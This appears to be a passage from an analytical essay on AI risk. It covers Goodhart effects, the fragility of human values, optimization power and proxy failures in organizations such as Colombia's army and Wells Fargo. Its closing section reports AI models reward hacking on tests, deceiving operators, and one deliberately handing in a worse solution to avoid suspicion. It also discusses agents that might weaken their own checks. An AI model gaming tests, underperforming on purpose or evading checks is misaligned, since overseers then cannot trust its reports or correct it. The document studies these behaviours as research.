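The distinction also limits the theorems, which apply most directly to a system that keeps optimizing the proxy. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then release a system with fixed parameters. This system no longer explicitly optimizes the proxy, though some researchers worry that it may act as if it had a goal. If it does, that goal could be the proxy, a distorted version of it or something else that happened to fit the training.

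### Rate times correction time

None of the calculations above mentions time. The best of 1,000 candidates has the same expected value whether the search takes a second or a year. The claim that enough optimization will break an imperfect proxy, where it holds at all, is therefore independent of takeoff speed in truth. Its force depends on how much optimization happens before somebody fixes the proxy:

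optimization before correction = rate of optimization × correction time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in a second model, where people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the AI off. People are certain to benefit if the AI wastes no resources, each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the AI moves the world only a limited distance between corrections. In effect, the AI must not change the world too quickly for people to react. It must also not stop them from changing the proxy.

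As a rough illustration, suppose the AI in the earlier example shifts resources from b to a at a steady rate, starting from the point where a is 80 and b is 20. Once it has moved 15.8 units, people are worse off than they were at the very beginning.

| Units moved per month | Correction time | Welfare when people step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 7.1 |
| 2 | 6 months | 6.6 |
| 3 | 6 months | 5.3 |
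| 3 | 2 months | 7.1 |

The first and last rows are the same because a takeoff that tripled the speed of both AI and people's corrections would change nothing. Correction seems unlikely to speed up by the same factor as AI. Someone has to notice that b is falling, although nobody measures b, and then others have to agree on what to do about it. AI could help with noticing the fall, and perhaps less with reaching agreement. Even at half a unit per month, the AI passes the 15.8 mark in under three years if nobody checks.

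Gao and colleagues' curves lead to a similar conclusion about training. Suppose developers divide the optimization into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements before each one. If every round goes as well as the first, the gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β ln(d/k))

so the damage depends on d/k, the distance covered per round. With twice as many rounds, developers could go twice as far before reaching the peak. The assumption behind this looks optimistic, since both the 2026 survey and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cite evidence that the gains from repeated retraining shrink.

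### Is it enough to stop early?

A developer might answer that we already know the solution, which is to stop optimizing before the peak and build better reward models so that the peak comes later. There is good support for this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping at the right moment would have kept the whole gain, and a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a goal containing very little information can be useful if the AI's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

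Finding the right amount of optimization requires an independent way to check true quality. Gao and colleagues could consult their gold model at any time, but developers normally watch some general measure of success, which can be misleading. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training in which the robot succeeds at its task more often while one specific kind of failure also becomes more common. A developer who waited for success to drop before stopping training would have stopped too late.

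Better rewards help, but the returns seem to diminish, as the logarithm in Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests. Combining several reward models protects less if they share the same early training, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. The 2026 survey adds that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not necessarily harder to fool. Frequent checks may help more. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* inserts periodic gold-standard audits into training and finds that frequent audits reduce undeserved reward. Such audits shorten correction time more than they improve the proxy.

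People want superhuman systems to do things nobody knows how to do, such as cure cancer, and early stopping makes this less likely by keeping a system close to ordinary behaviour. Stopping training early also doesn't necessarily stop a finished agent from searching hard for ways to meet a goal that someone gives it later. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

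The objection is therefore strong for tasks like summarizing an article, where someone can soon check whether the summary is good. It is much weaker for a plan to run a national power grid for thirty years, because people might have to wait most of that time to learn whether the plan was good or only looked good.

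## Are human values fragile?

How much people lose when a proxy leaves something out depends on what they value. In the two-resource example, welfare falls without limit only if people cannot do without either resource. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about human values in general, arguing that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

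Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly every human value except this one would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not care whether the discovery or the friend is real. It could spend eternity having these feelings and doing nothing. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he is not sure that such a mind is possible.

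The orthogonality thesis implies only that a mind without boredom could exist, and Goodhart effects concern what happens to a proxy when it is optimized. Fragility is a claim about how much value would be left in a future shaped by such a mind or such optimization. Someone could accept the first two ideas and still expect a world run by minds with slightly odd values to be fairly good.

Yudkowsky says that losing some single values would ruin everything, but losing others would not. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pursuits he could not understand. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, and suggests that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just a few such qualities. His claim is that a future without certain values is nearly worthless. Readers often take away a broader claim, that any slight mistake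 in a mind's values ruins a future that the mind optimizes hard enough. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without boredom, because it needs to explore only until further searching is no longer useful. Someone who moves to a new town could try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one every night for life. Most people would get tired of it, but other minds might not.

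### Measuring optimization power

Yudkowsky defines optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

bits = log₂(1 / share)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which comes to 2 bits of optimisation, and each further bit halves that fraction. This measures the agent's results, not its cleverness, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things.

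A small error in an agent's values can be harmless at low power and disastrous at high power. Suppose one possible future in a million consists of a single experience on repeat, and a mind without boredom ranks these futures highest and all others exactly as people would. With 3 bits of power, it can steer into the top eighth of its ranking. If it is equally likely to land anywhere in that eighth, its chance of ending up in a repetitive future is 1 in 125,000. With 20 bits, it can steer into roughly the top millionth, where every future is repetitive.

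| Optimization power | Part of its ranking the mind reaches | Chance of a repeating future |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | Top 1 in 8 | 0.0008% |
| 10 bits | Top 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 17 bits | Top 1 in 131,072 | 13% |
| 20 bits | Top 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |

At 10 bits of optimization this mind is very useful, since it nearly always produces a future that people would also rank in the top thousandth. At 20 bits it always produces a worthless one. If it misjudged only one future in a trillion, its futures would become worthless at 40 bits. Halving the error therefore adds only one bit of safe optimization. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries (40 bits) to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

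The type of error matters as well as its size. The example assumes that the mind ranks the bad futures highest. If it wrongly ranked them halfway down, more power would make them less likely.

### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole value. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this tells us little about smaller errors. A drawing of a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, and Grace suspects that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down this way. If an AI learns our values as well as programs now learn faces, its errors should be small. Grace cannot describe a small error that would be a disaster, and wonders whether it would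 be a slightly different idea of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

Yudkowsky does sometimes make the claim about small errors. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall quickly. The best argument Carlsmith has found for this is the extremal Goodhart effect. Two similar sets of values may agree only about familiar outcomes, so the outcome a powerful optimizer chooses may be no better for us than one picked at random. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement breaks down.

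A program that draws faces has an easier job than a powerful optimizer, because it only has to produce a typical face, not search all possible images for the most face-like one. Gao and colleagues' reward models also scored ordinary answers well, but they gave high scores to bad answers once the answers were heavily optimized to score well. Grace's objection is therefore strong for an AI that does what a decent person would typically do, and weaker for one that searches for the best possible future according to what it has learned.

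Grace also mentions that the comparison would fail entirely if training accidentally produced a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. Its real values could be almost anything, no matter how well it had learned ours.

### From odd values to a takeover

Even if small errors in an AI's values would ruin a future it controlled, the AI might never try to take control. Thorstad's green-tea example showed that a slightly misaligned system need not be a threat. It becomes one if, for example, it values something so much that an amount it could get would outweigh people's loss of power. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping".

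Thorstad does not find such faults in the usual examples of misalignment. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring chests, but it was a very simple system. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems meet a wider range of situations, and notes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys misses the point.

This is a good reason not to treat all misalignment as dangerous, but whether a small fault swamps human control also depends on how many resources the system can reach. Suppose a system assigns a value of 1 to people keeping control, and one billionth to each star's worth of people drinking green tea. While its plans cover only the Earth, the tea will never outweigh human control. A billion stars' worth would equal it, and the Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars. If the value of tea levelled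 off at 0.01, no number of stars would be enough. A slight fault can therefore become a large one with scale, but only if the value the system places on the wrong thing keeps growing.

Fragility could also give an AI a reason to fight people, who would use the future for their own values. If small errors in values make a future nearly worthless, an AI with slightly different values would find our future about as worthless as we would find its future. Cooperation would then offer the AI very little, so it could do better by fighting even with a low chance of winning.

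### People have different values too

People also disagree about what is good, and they would probably still disagree after long reflection. Even one person might reach different views depending on how the reflection went. Grace concludes that human values are a range rather than a single set of values. An AI whose values fell within that range would do no worse, on average, than some other person in charge of the future.

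Carlsmith notes that the extremal Goodhart argument sets no threshold for how small a difference in values is safe, so it seems to apply to other people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live among pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would be almost as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on how moral systems that agree about charity and theft can diverge in extreme cases. A utilitarian might end up filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

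If most people would be terrible absolute rulers by one another's standards, Carlsmith argues, we should pay more attention to the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they manage to live together partly because none of them can remake the world alone. But a balance of power among AI systems would not be enough. If one wants only staples and another only thumbtacks, they could peacefully divide the universe and leave nothing for us, so agents with good values need some power too.

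A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks the argument from differing values would also count against ordinary population growth, which adds people who do not share our values and reduces our relative power. The commenter doubts that a person would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion, but accepts that AI systems could be different if they were warlike or united against people. I think the comparison works for newcomers who trade and obey the law, but not for any that could rule without the rest of us.

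### How narrow is the target?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask a broader question in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future. If humanity survives, what share of the best achievable value will it get? They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half of that value, and argue that only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

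In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If five factors are scored at random, a future better than three quarters of the alternatives is worth 0.034.

The same model shows how small errors differ from missing parts. If every factor falls short of perfection by a share e, the future is worth

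(1 − e)ᴺ

where N is the number of factors.

| Number of factors | Each falls 1% short | Each falls 10% short | One is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 0 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 0 |

With five factors, Grace is right that small errors do little harm, and Yudkowsky is right that a missing part is fatal. With hundreds of factors, small errors are fatal too. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether multiplying them is the right model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, such as those full of suffering, which makes it too optimistic.

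MacAskill and Moorhouse also call a theory of value "fussy" if it counts few futures as close to the best, and they find that most plausible theories are fussy. If value is proportional to resources, filling the Milky Way with happy people achieves only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that cap the total value of good things can still be fussy, because a very small proportion of bad things, spread over enough stars, may cancel most of the good.

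A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being a catastrophe. Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but few people would call it a disaster. The repeating future and the universe of paperclips are much closer to extinction. These essays support the claim that the best futures are hard to reach, but they give much less support to the claim that a small error in an AI's values would ruin everything.

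Differences between human values matter more as people gain more power to optimize for them. People now widely agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, partly because these help with almost any aim. As technology lets people optimize for narrower things, a life designed for the most pleasure will look less and less like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

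A narrow target can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree on the right aim, and put more hope in trade. One group might want a comfortable civilization in the Milky Way, and another might want as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the second group takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well between groups that want all the resources for slightly different purposes, and threats could undo the gains. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has good values. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10 percent.

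### Speed, optimization power and control

A mind without boredom would waste the future just as thoroughly whether it took a day or a century to gain control. The truth of either version of the fragility claim therefore does not depend on takeoff speed.

The strength of the fragility argument depends partly on optimization power, since the mind in the table was very useful at 10 bits and ruinous at 20. A slow takeoff delays the point at which systems become that powerful but does not prevent it. People could use the time to reduce errors, though in that example a thousandfold reduction would offset only about 10 more bits of optimization.

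The share of the world that one set of values controls probably matters more. Suppose a flawed mind controls a share s of all resources and gets only 2 percent of their potential value, while people use the rest perfectly. The future is then worth

(1 − s) + 0.02s

of the best possible one. This is 2 percent if the mind controls everything, 51 percent if it controls half and 90 percent if it controls a tenth. The formula assumes that value adds up across regions and that the mind leaves everyone else alone, which the fussiest theories and the possibility of threats both call into question.

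People's protection depends on how much of the world they, or systems with good enough values, still control. The number of AI systems does not tell us how large that share is. A thousand copies of one model have the same flaw, so the shares they control add up, and a thousand systems with different fatal flaws would waste their shares in different ways. A sudden takeoff makes it more likely that people and systems with good enough values will control close to nothing, so the argument from fragility is stronger if takeoff is fast. But companies and governments could also leave people with just as little by gradually handing most of their decisions to copies of one model over thirty years.

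## Proxy failures in organizations as evidence of severity

The theorems about proxies do not establish how much harm a capable agent would do if it pursued a bad target for years. Organizations provide some evidence, because armies, schools, banks and governments have set numerical targets for clever people who very much wanted to meet them.

### Colombia's body counts

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002 and set out to defeat the country's left-wing guerrillas. The armed forces nearly tripled in size by the end of the decade, and soldiers could earn money, leave, medals and promotions by killing enemy fighters. Some soldiers began to abduct or lure away civilians, kill them, put weapons on the bodies and report them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives".

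*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret 2005 army directive that shows how weak the controls were. It offered rewards for killing or capturing members of armed groups, with no limit on the total paid for low-ranking ones. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and soldiers could use intelligence gathered afterwards to justify a killing. The money was meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them received it.

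Acemoglu and colleagues followed Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using a Jesuit organization's records of killings. As they had predicted, false positives rose more after the rewards began in places where colonels commanded more of the brigades and in places where local courts were weak. They had expected the first pattern because promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in an officer's career. Deaths of real guerrillas fell over the same years, so the extra civilian deaths were not simply a by-product of heavier fighting. Security did not noticeably improve in the areas with more colonels.

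They do not claim to have measured a causal effect, since something else that changed in those areas might explain the pattern. But the areas showed no sign of diverging before the rewards began, and the difference disappeared after 2008, when press reports about the army's murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, led the government to end the rewards. After a general replaced a colonel in one brigade and began to investigate, reported killings there fell from 181 to 60 a year.

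Colombia's peace tribunal, known by its Spanish initials JEP, is still counting the victims of false positives. *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* reports that in 2021 the tribunal put the number at 6,402 for 2002 to 2008. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports a newer list of 7,961 named victims from 1990 to 2016. It also reports that the tribunal has established when, where and how 2,702 people were killed between 2002 and 2008. These deaths peaked at 856 in 2007. Some false positives predate Uribe, so the rewards did not create the practice, but it became far more common while they were in place.

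The JEP (2025) also examined a representative sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them (76 percent) were false. These units were already under investigation, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole army, but it shows how far a measure can diverge from what it is supposed to track. From 2005, commanders in one brigade had to commit to a minimum number of kills. The brigade later raised the target by 20 percent and then by 10 percent over the previous year's result, regardless of a unit's size or purpose. Squads set up to fight kidnapping and extortion began to report combat deaths, and their members received bicycles, clothes and household appliances.

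From the first half of 2006 at the latest, brigade commanders received reports of mass killings from the Red Cross, the United Nations and Colombia's ombudsman, and dismissed them as "legal warfare". By then the defence ministry was encouraging captures over kills, but the brigades kept demanding kills. Of the 604 victims, 440 died in 2006 and 2007.

### Why rewarding one task distorts the others

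Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation of such distortions in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal is someone who delegates work, such as an employer, and an agent is the person who does it. Their result requires only that an agent has several tasks, that the principal can measure some better than others, and that time spent on one makes the others more burdensome. It holds even if everyone is honest.

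Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how the hours are split between drilling for a test and teaching pupils to reason. The teacher will split the hours evenly if the school asks, but if the school then pays even a tiny bonus for test scores, all 40 hours will go to drilling. If what pupils learn is the product of the two kinds of hours, it drops from 20 × 20 = 400 to 40 × 0 = 0. Pupils would still learn nothing if a bigger bonus led the teacher to work 50 hours, because all 50 would go to drilling.

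Real teachers do mind, so the shift is usually partial. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, it may be best to reward the measurable one only weakly or not at all. This helps explain why so many jobs pay a fixed salary. Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Acemoglu and colleagues adapt this model to an officer who can put effort into real fighting, a, or into faking results, f. Leaving out luck and accidental deaths, the officer's superiors see

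reported result = a + αf

where α, between 0 and 1, is how easily false results pass for real ones. Effective courts make α small. To see how the model behaves, let the officer earn one point per unit of reported result, and let effort cost ½(a² + f²) + ½af. The last term means that faking makes real fighting more costly, and the reverse. The officer's best choices are then as follows.

| How easily faking passes (α) | Effort on real fighting | Effort on faking | Reported result |
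|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

From the top row to the bottom, real effort falls by a third while the reported result rises by a third. Anyone who looks only at the reports will think the army is doing better. Doubling the reward doubles every number in the table, so a large reward does great harm if courts are weak but causes no faking if α stays at 0.5 or below.

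The officer's payoff also rises by a third from the top row to the bottom, so an officer with enough influence has a reason to weaken the courts. Acemoglu and colleagues derive this incentive under some conditions in their fuller model. They also find that local judicial institutions got worse during the reward period in places where colonels led more of the brigades. Similarly, a check on an AI agent may work at the start but not last if the agent gains by removing it.

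### Tests, bank accounts and accidental deaths

Data from Chicago give a better idea of how common cheating is. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers on standardized tests between 1993 and 2000. They flagged elementary classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next and where the answers also formed suspicious patterns, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. It became more common in low-achieving classrooms after 1996, when the city began to penalize schools with poor results and hold back pupils with low scores. When Chicago retested some classrooms in 2002, scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged but held up in the others.

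Teachers did more than change answers. In a 2005 study of the same policy, Jacob found that scores on the high-stakes test rose a good deal, but that teachers also placed more pupils in special education and moved effort away from lower-stakes subjects such as science and social studies. Most of this was legal, and Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts it.

Wells Fargo wanted each customer household to hold eight of its products, such as accounts and credit cards, and pressed branch staff to meet daily sales quotas. Staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. American regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, when an estimated 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications were involved. A later review raised the possible total to 3.5 million accounts since 2009. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for such practices but kept the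 quotas. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on staff in 2013.

There were very many false accounts, but most customers lost little money directly. The bank first refunded about $2.6 million in wrongly charged fees, compared with the $3 billion it paid in 2020 to settle federal investigations. How far a proxy has drifted from its purpose is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it has done.

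In 2004, China's central government began giving each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials whose province exceeded them would find it harder to win promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that many provinces reported death counts just below their ceilings and few reported counts just above. Accidents alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that tied the promotion of city officials to safety. That could be because roads and mines became safer or because more officials had a reason to hide deaths, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement was real.

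### A target that mostly worked

England's waiting-time targets for hospital treatment are the main counterexample. From 2001, the government set maximum waits, tightened them over time and published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared England with Scotland, which had a very similar health service but did not adopt the policy. The share of patients on the list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though by different amounts. A 2010 follow-up found no sign that hospitals had done this by neglecting less closely monitored care or by sending patients home in worse health.

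*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) documents how hospitals and ambulance services gamed some of their targets. Emergency departments had to treat patients within four hours of arrival, so some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be treated within that time. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some recorded an implausible number of arrivals just under the limit. The worst harm occurred at an eye hospital in Bristol, which met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, for which there was no target. As a result, an estimated 25 people lost some of their sight over two years.

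The policy still seems to have done more good than harm. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, whereas a body count is at best an indirect measure of national security. Patients also know whether they have had their operation and can complain if a hospital falsely claims they have. The civilians killed as false positives could not dispute the reports of their deaths, and commanders ignored the families who tried to.

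### From organizations to AI

Famous failures are a selected sample, so they don't show how often targets fail. If 10,000 organizations each set a target and 1 in 500 targets ends in scandal, there will be 20 scandals, even though 99.8 percent of the targets caused none. The Chicago estimate avoids much of this problem because Jacob and Levitt searched a whole school system instead of starting from known cheats. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite studies in which stronger incentives for public servants in developing countries generally worked, usually where some monitoring existed. A scheme for nurses in India backfired where there was little monitoring.

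The selection does not explain everything, though. Acemoglu and colleagues describe American officers in Vietnam who had to meet body counts to win promotion, and police in the Philippines whose unit received cash for each drug suspect killed and nothing for an arrest. In both cases, people killed civilians or suspects who should have lived. When an organization rewards killings and relies on the killers to report who the dead were, such failures do not look like rare bad luck.

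Most people have scruples, and most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of cheating even when the stakes were high. But an organization can filter out people whose scruples keep them from meeting its targets. One Colombian officer confessed that his brigade forced out or moved those who missed their kill quota. Reinforcement learning could filter out scruples more thoroughly, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A language model may start with many scruples learned from human writing, but this training could weaken any that lower its score.

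Using copies of one AI model makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 10,000 teachers each have an independent 5 percent chance of cheating. About 500 will cheat, and the number will hardly vary from year to year. If one AI model runs all 10,000 classrooms and has a 5 percent chance of being a system that cheats, the average is still 500, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that cheating occurs in all 10,000 classrooms at once. Real copies would face different circumstances, so the actual distribution probably lies between these two cases. Copies also make repair easier, because retraining one model could fix every classroom, while dismissing one dishonest teacher does nothing about the others.

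Misconduct by AI systems also comes to light differently. Wells Fargo could not keep its quotas secret because thousands of employees knew about them and some talked to a reporter. Copies of an AI might never talk, but developers can record everything a system does and put it through the same situation a thousand times, which is impossible with a human officer. Whether this makes AI easier to supervise than an army depends on whether anyone examines the records and acts on them. The records alone would not be enough, since Colombian commanders also had plenty of evidence.

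Speed also matters here. If the 3.5 million accounts at Wells Fargo were all false, staff were opening about 450,000 a year. Software opening them ten times as fast would open more than 12 million between the newspaper's report and the fine, unless the regulators also moved faster.

### What principal-agent research can show

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this kind of problem gets worse as agents become more capable. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Christiano's scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong targets. Hanson pointed out that economists have studied principals and agents for decades, and their models do not generally show smarter agents doing more damage. Agents gain a limited extra payment from their position, known as an agency rent. Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen,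 who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse by hiring more capable managers.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson took up this argument in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020). They agreed that the research does not show that smarter agents bring disaster, but thought it was also weak evidence against Christiano's scenario. Economists' models rarely include a principal much less capable than the agent. They usually assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay, and small changes in these and other assumptions can change the results. Carlier and Davidson also thought agency rents were too narrow a measure of what can go wrong.

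In Colombia, for example, one soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days of holiday. Measured by what the soldiers gained, this failure was tiny, but the harm fell almost entirely on the victim, who was neither principal nor agent.

The officer model suggests why Hanson's question has no general answer. In the row where α is 0.7, if a new skill makes faking half as hard for the officer and changes nothing else, effort on faking triples, from 0.27 to 0.80, and effort on real fighting falls from 0.87 to 0.60. If the skill makes real fighting half as hard instead, the officer stops faking. A more capable agent is therefore better or worse for the principal depending on whether it improves faster at the job or at appearing to do the job. The child king would be safe with capable managers as long as somebody else at court could check the accounts.

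Whether it is easier for an AI system to do a task well or to game the measure of success may depend on the task. A better coding system will often find it easier to write a correct program than to fool a thorough set of tests. Gaming the measure is more likely to be the easier option when the task is to make a plan whose results take decades to appear.

### Corporations as a test of the argument

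Grace uses companies to argue that the case for AI risk proves too much. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals people have. A company that pursues only revenue might serve people well for a while and then gather enough influence to harm them. Companies also seek power and can do things far beyond any individual's ability. If these facts were enough to make disaster likely, we should expect companies to destroy the world, but hardly anyone does. They cause real problems, which other organized groups mostly keep under control.

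Grace suggests some possible replies. For example, companies consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and companies may not be smart or coherent enough to be dangerous in the same way. But she argues that anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument for AI risk and then show that AI differs in that respect.

This demand is fair, and it defeats any version of the argument that goes straight from "capable, with slightly wrong goals" to catastrophe. Two of the differences between companies and AI systems look substantial. A company needs the cooperation of thousands of employees, who have families and consciences and can resign or go to the police, while a company run by AI systems would need far fewer people. How well people can coordinate also limits what a company can do, and many copies of one system might coordinate much better. But both differences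 depend on more than the systems' intelligence, including how much work people hand over, how similar the systems are, and whether outsiders can still overrule them.

Having human members is also a weaker safeguard for an organization than it sounds. The Colombian brigades had human members, and the killing stopped only after outsiders who did not answer to the army, mainly journalists, made it public. Accountability took much longer. In November 2026, the tribunal named ten retired generals among those most responsible. Three of them refuse to accept responsibility and will face an adversarial process. *Five Colombian ex-soldiers sentenced for killing civilians* (2026) reports that a judgment issued the same month was only the court's third.

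China had no such outsiders during the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Local officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors, and the state took its share of grain based on those reports. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. Forced collectivization and the punishment of critics were also causes, but the case shows that proxy failures can contribute to harm on a scale far beyond Colombia's.

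So we can reasonably expect that a capable agent with a badly chosen target and no independent check could kill a great many people over several years, and might weaken whatever checks it faced. The evidence does not support extinction or a permanent loss of control. People eventually changed the policy in every case, because somebody outside the failing system, or a rival within it, still had the power to do so. An argument from these cases to human disempowerment needs a separate reason to think that AI systems would leave nobody with that power.

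## What current AI systems show

Organizations consist of people, so their failures are only indirect evidence about AI. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have published direct evidence of what AI systems do when they can cheat on a test or when someone is about to switch them off. These observations hold however fast AI improves, because the systems already exist, but it is harder to tell which premises they support.

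### Cheating on tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that the newest models were reward hacking. On a task to speed up a model's training, METR tried adding different instructions to the prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
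|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs. The difference between 70 and 80 percent would then be two runs, too few to say which instruction works best, though none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

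This supports premise 5, that developers struggle to specify goals, though the difficulty differs from the one in Bostrom's examples. The instruction "Do not cheat" clearly described what METR wanted, and the model cheated anyway. Some models may have misjudged what counts as cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's chain of thought (the notes it writes before it acts), and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But misjudgment doesn't explain the behavior of models that wrote about how to fool the grader.

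By 2026 the cheating had become more elaborate. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a different benchmark. According to the audit, 63 percent of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. Cheating can also make AI look more capable than it is. At that rate, a model that succeeded on 80 percent of tasks would have solved only about 30 percent itself.

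Developers describe similar cases in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one from the card for Claude Mythos. A model saw correct answers it should not have seen, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This fits Marks's expectation that early deception will be clumsy, since the model wrote its reason where people could read it.

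METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked for such behaviour in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents of agents overreaching or deceiving their operators, and found cheating in 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks. The 44 incidents do not show how often agents misbehave. METR (2026) explains that they come from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, so a company that searches harder will seem to have worse models.

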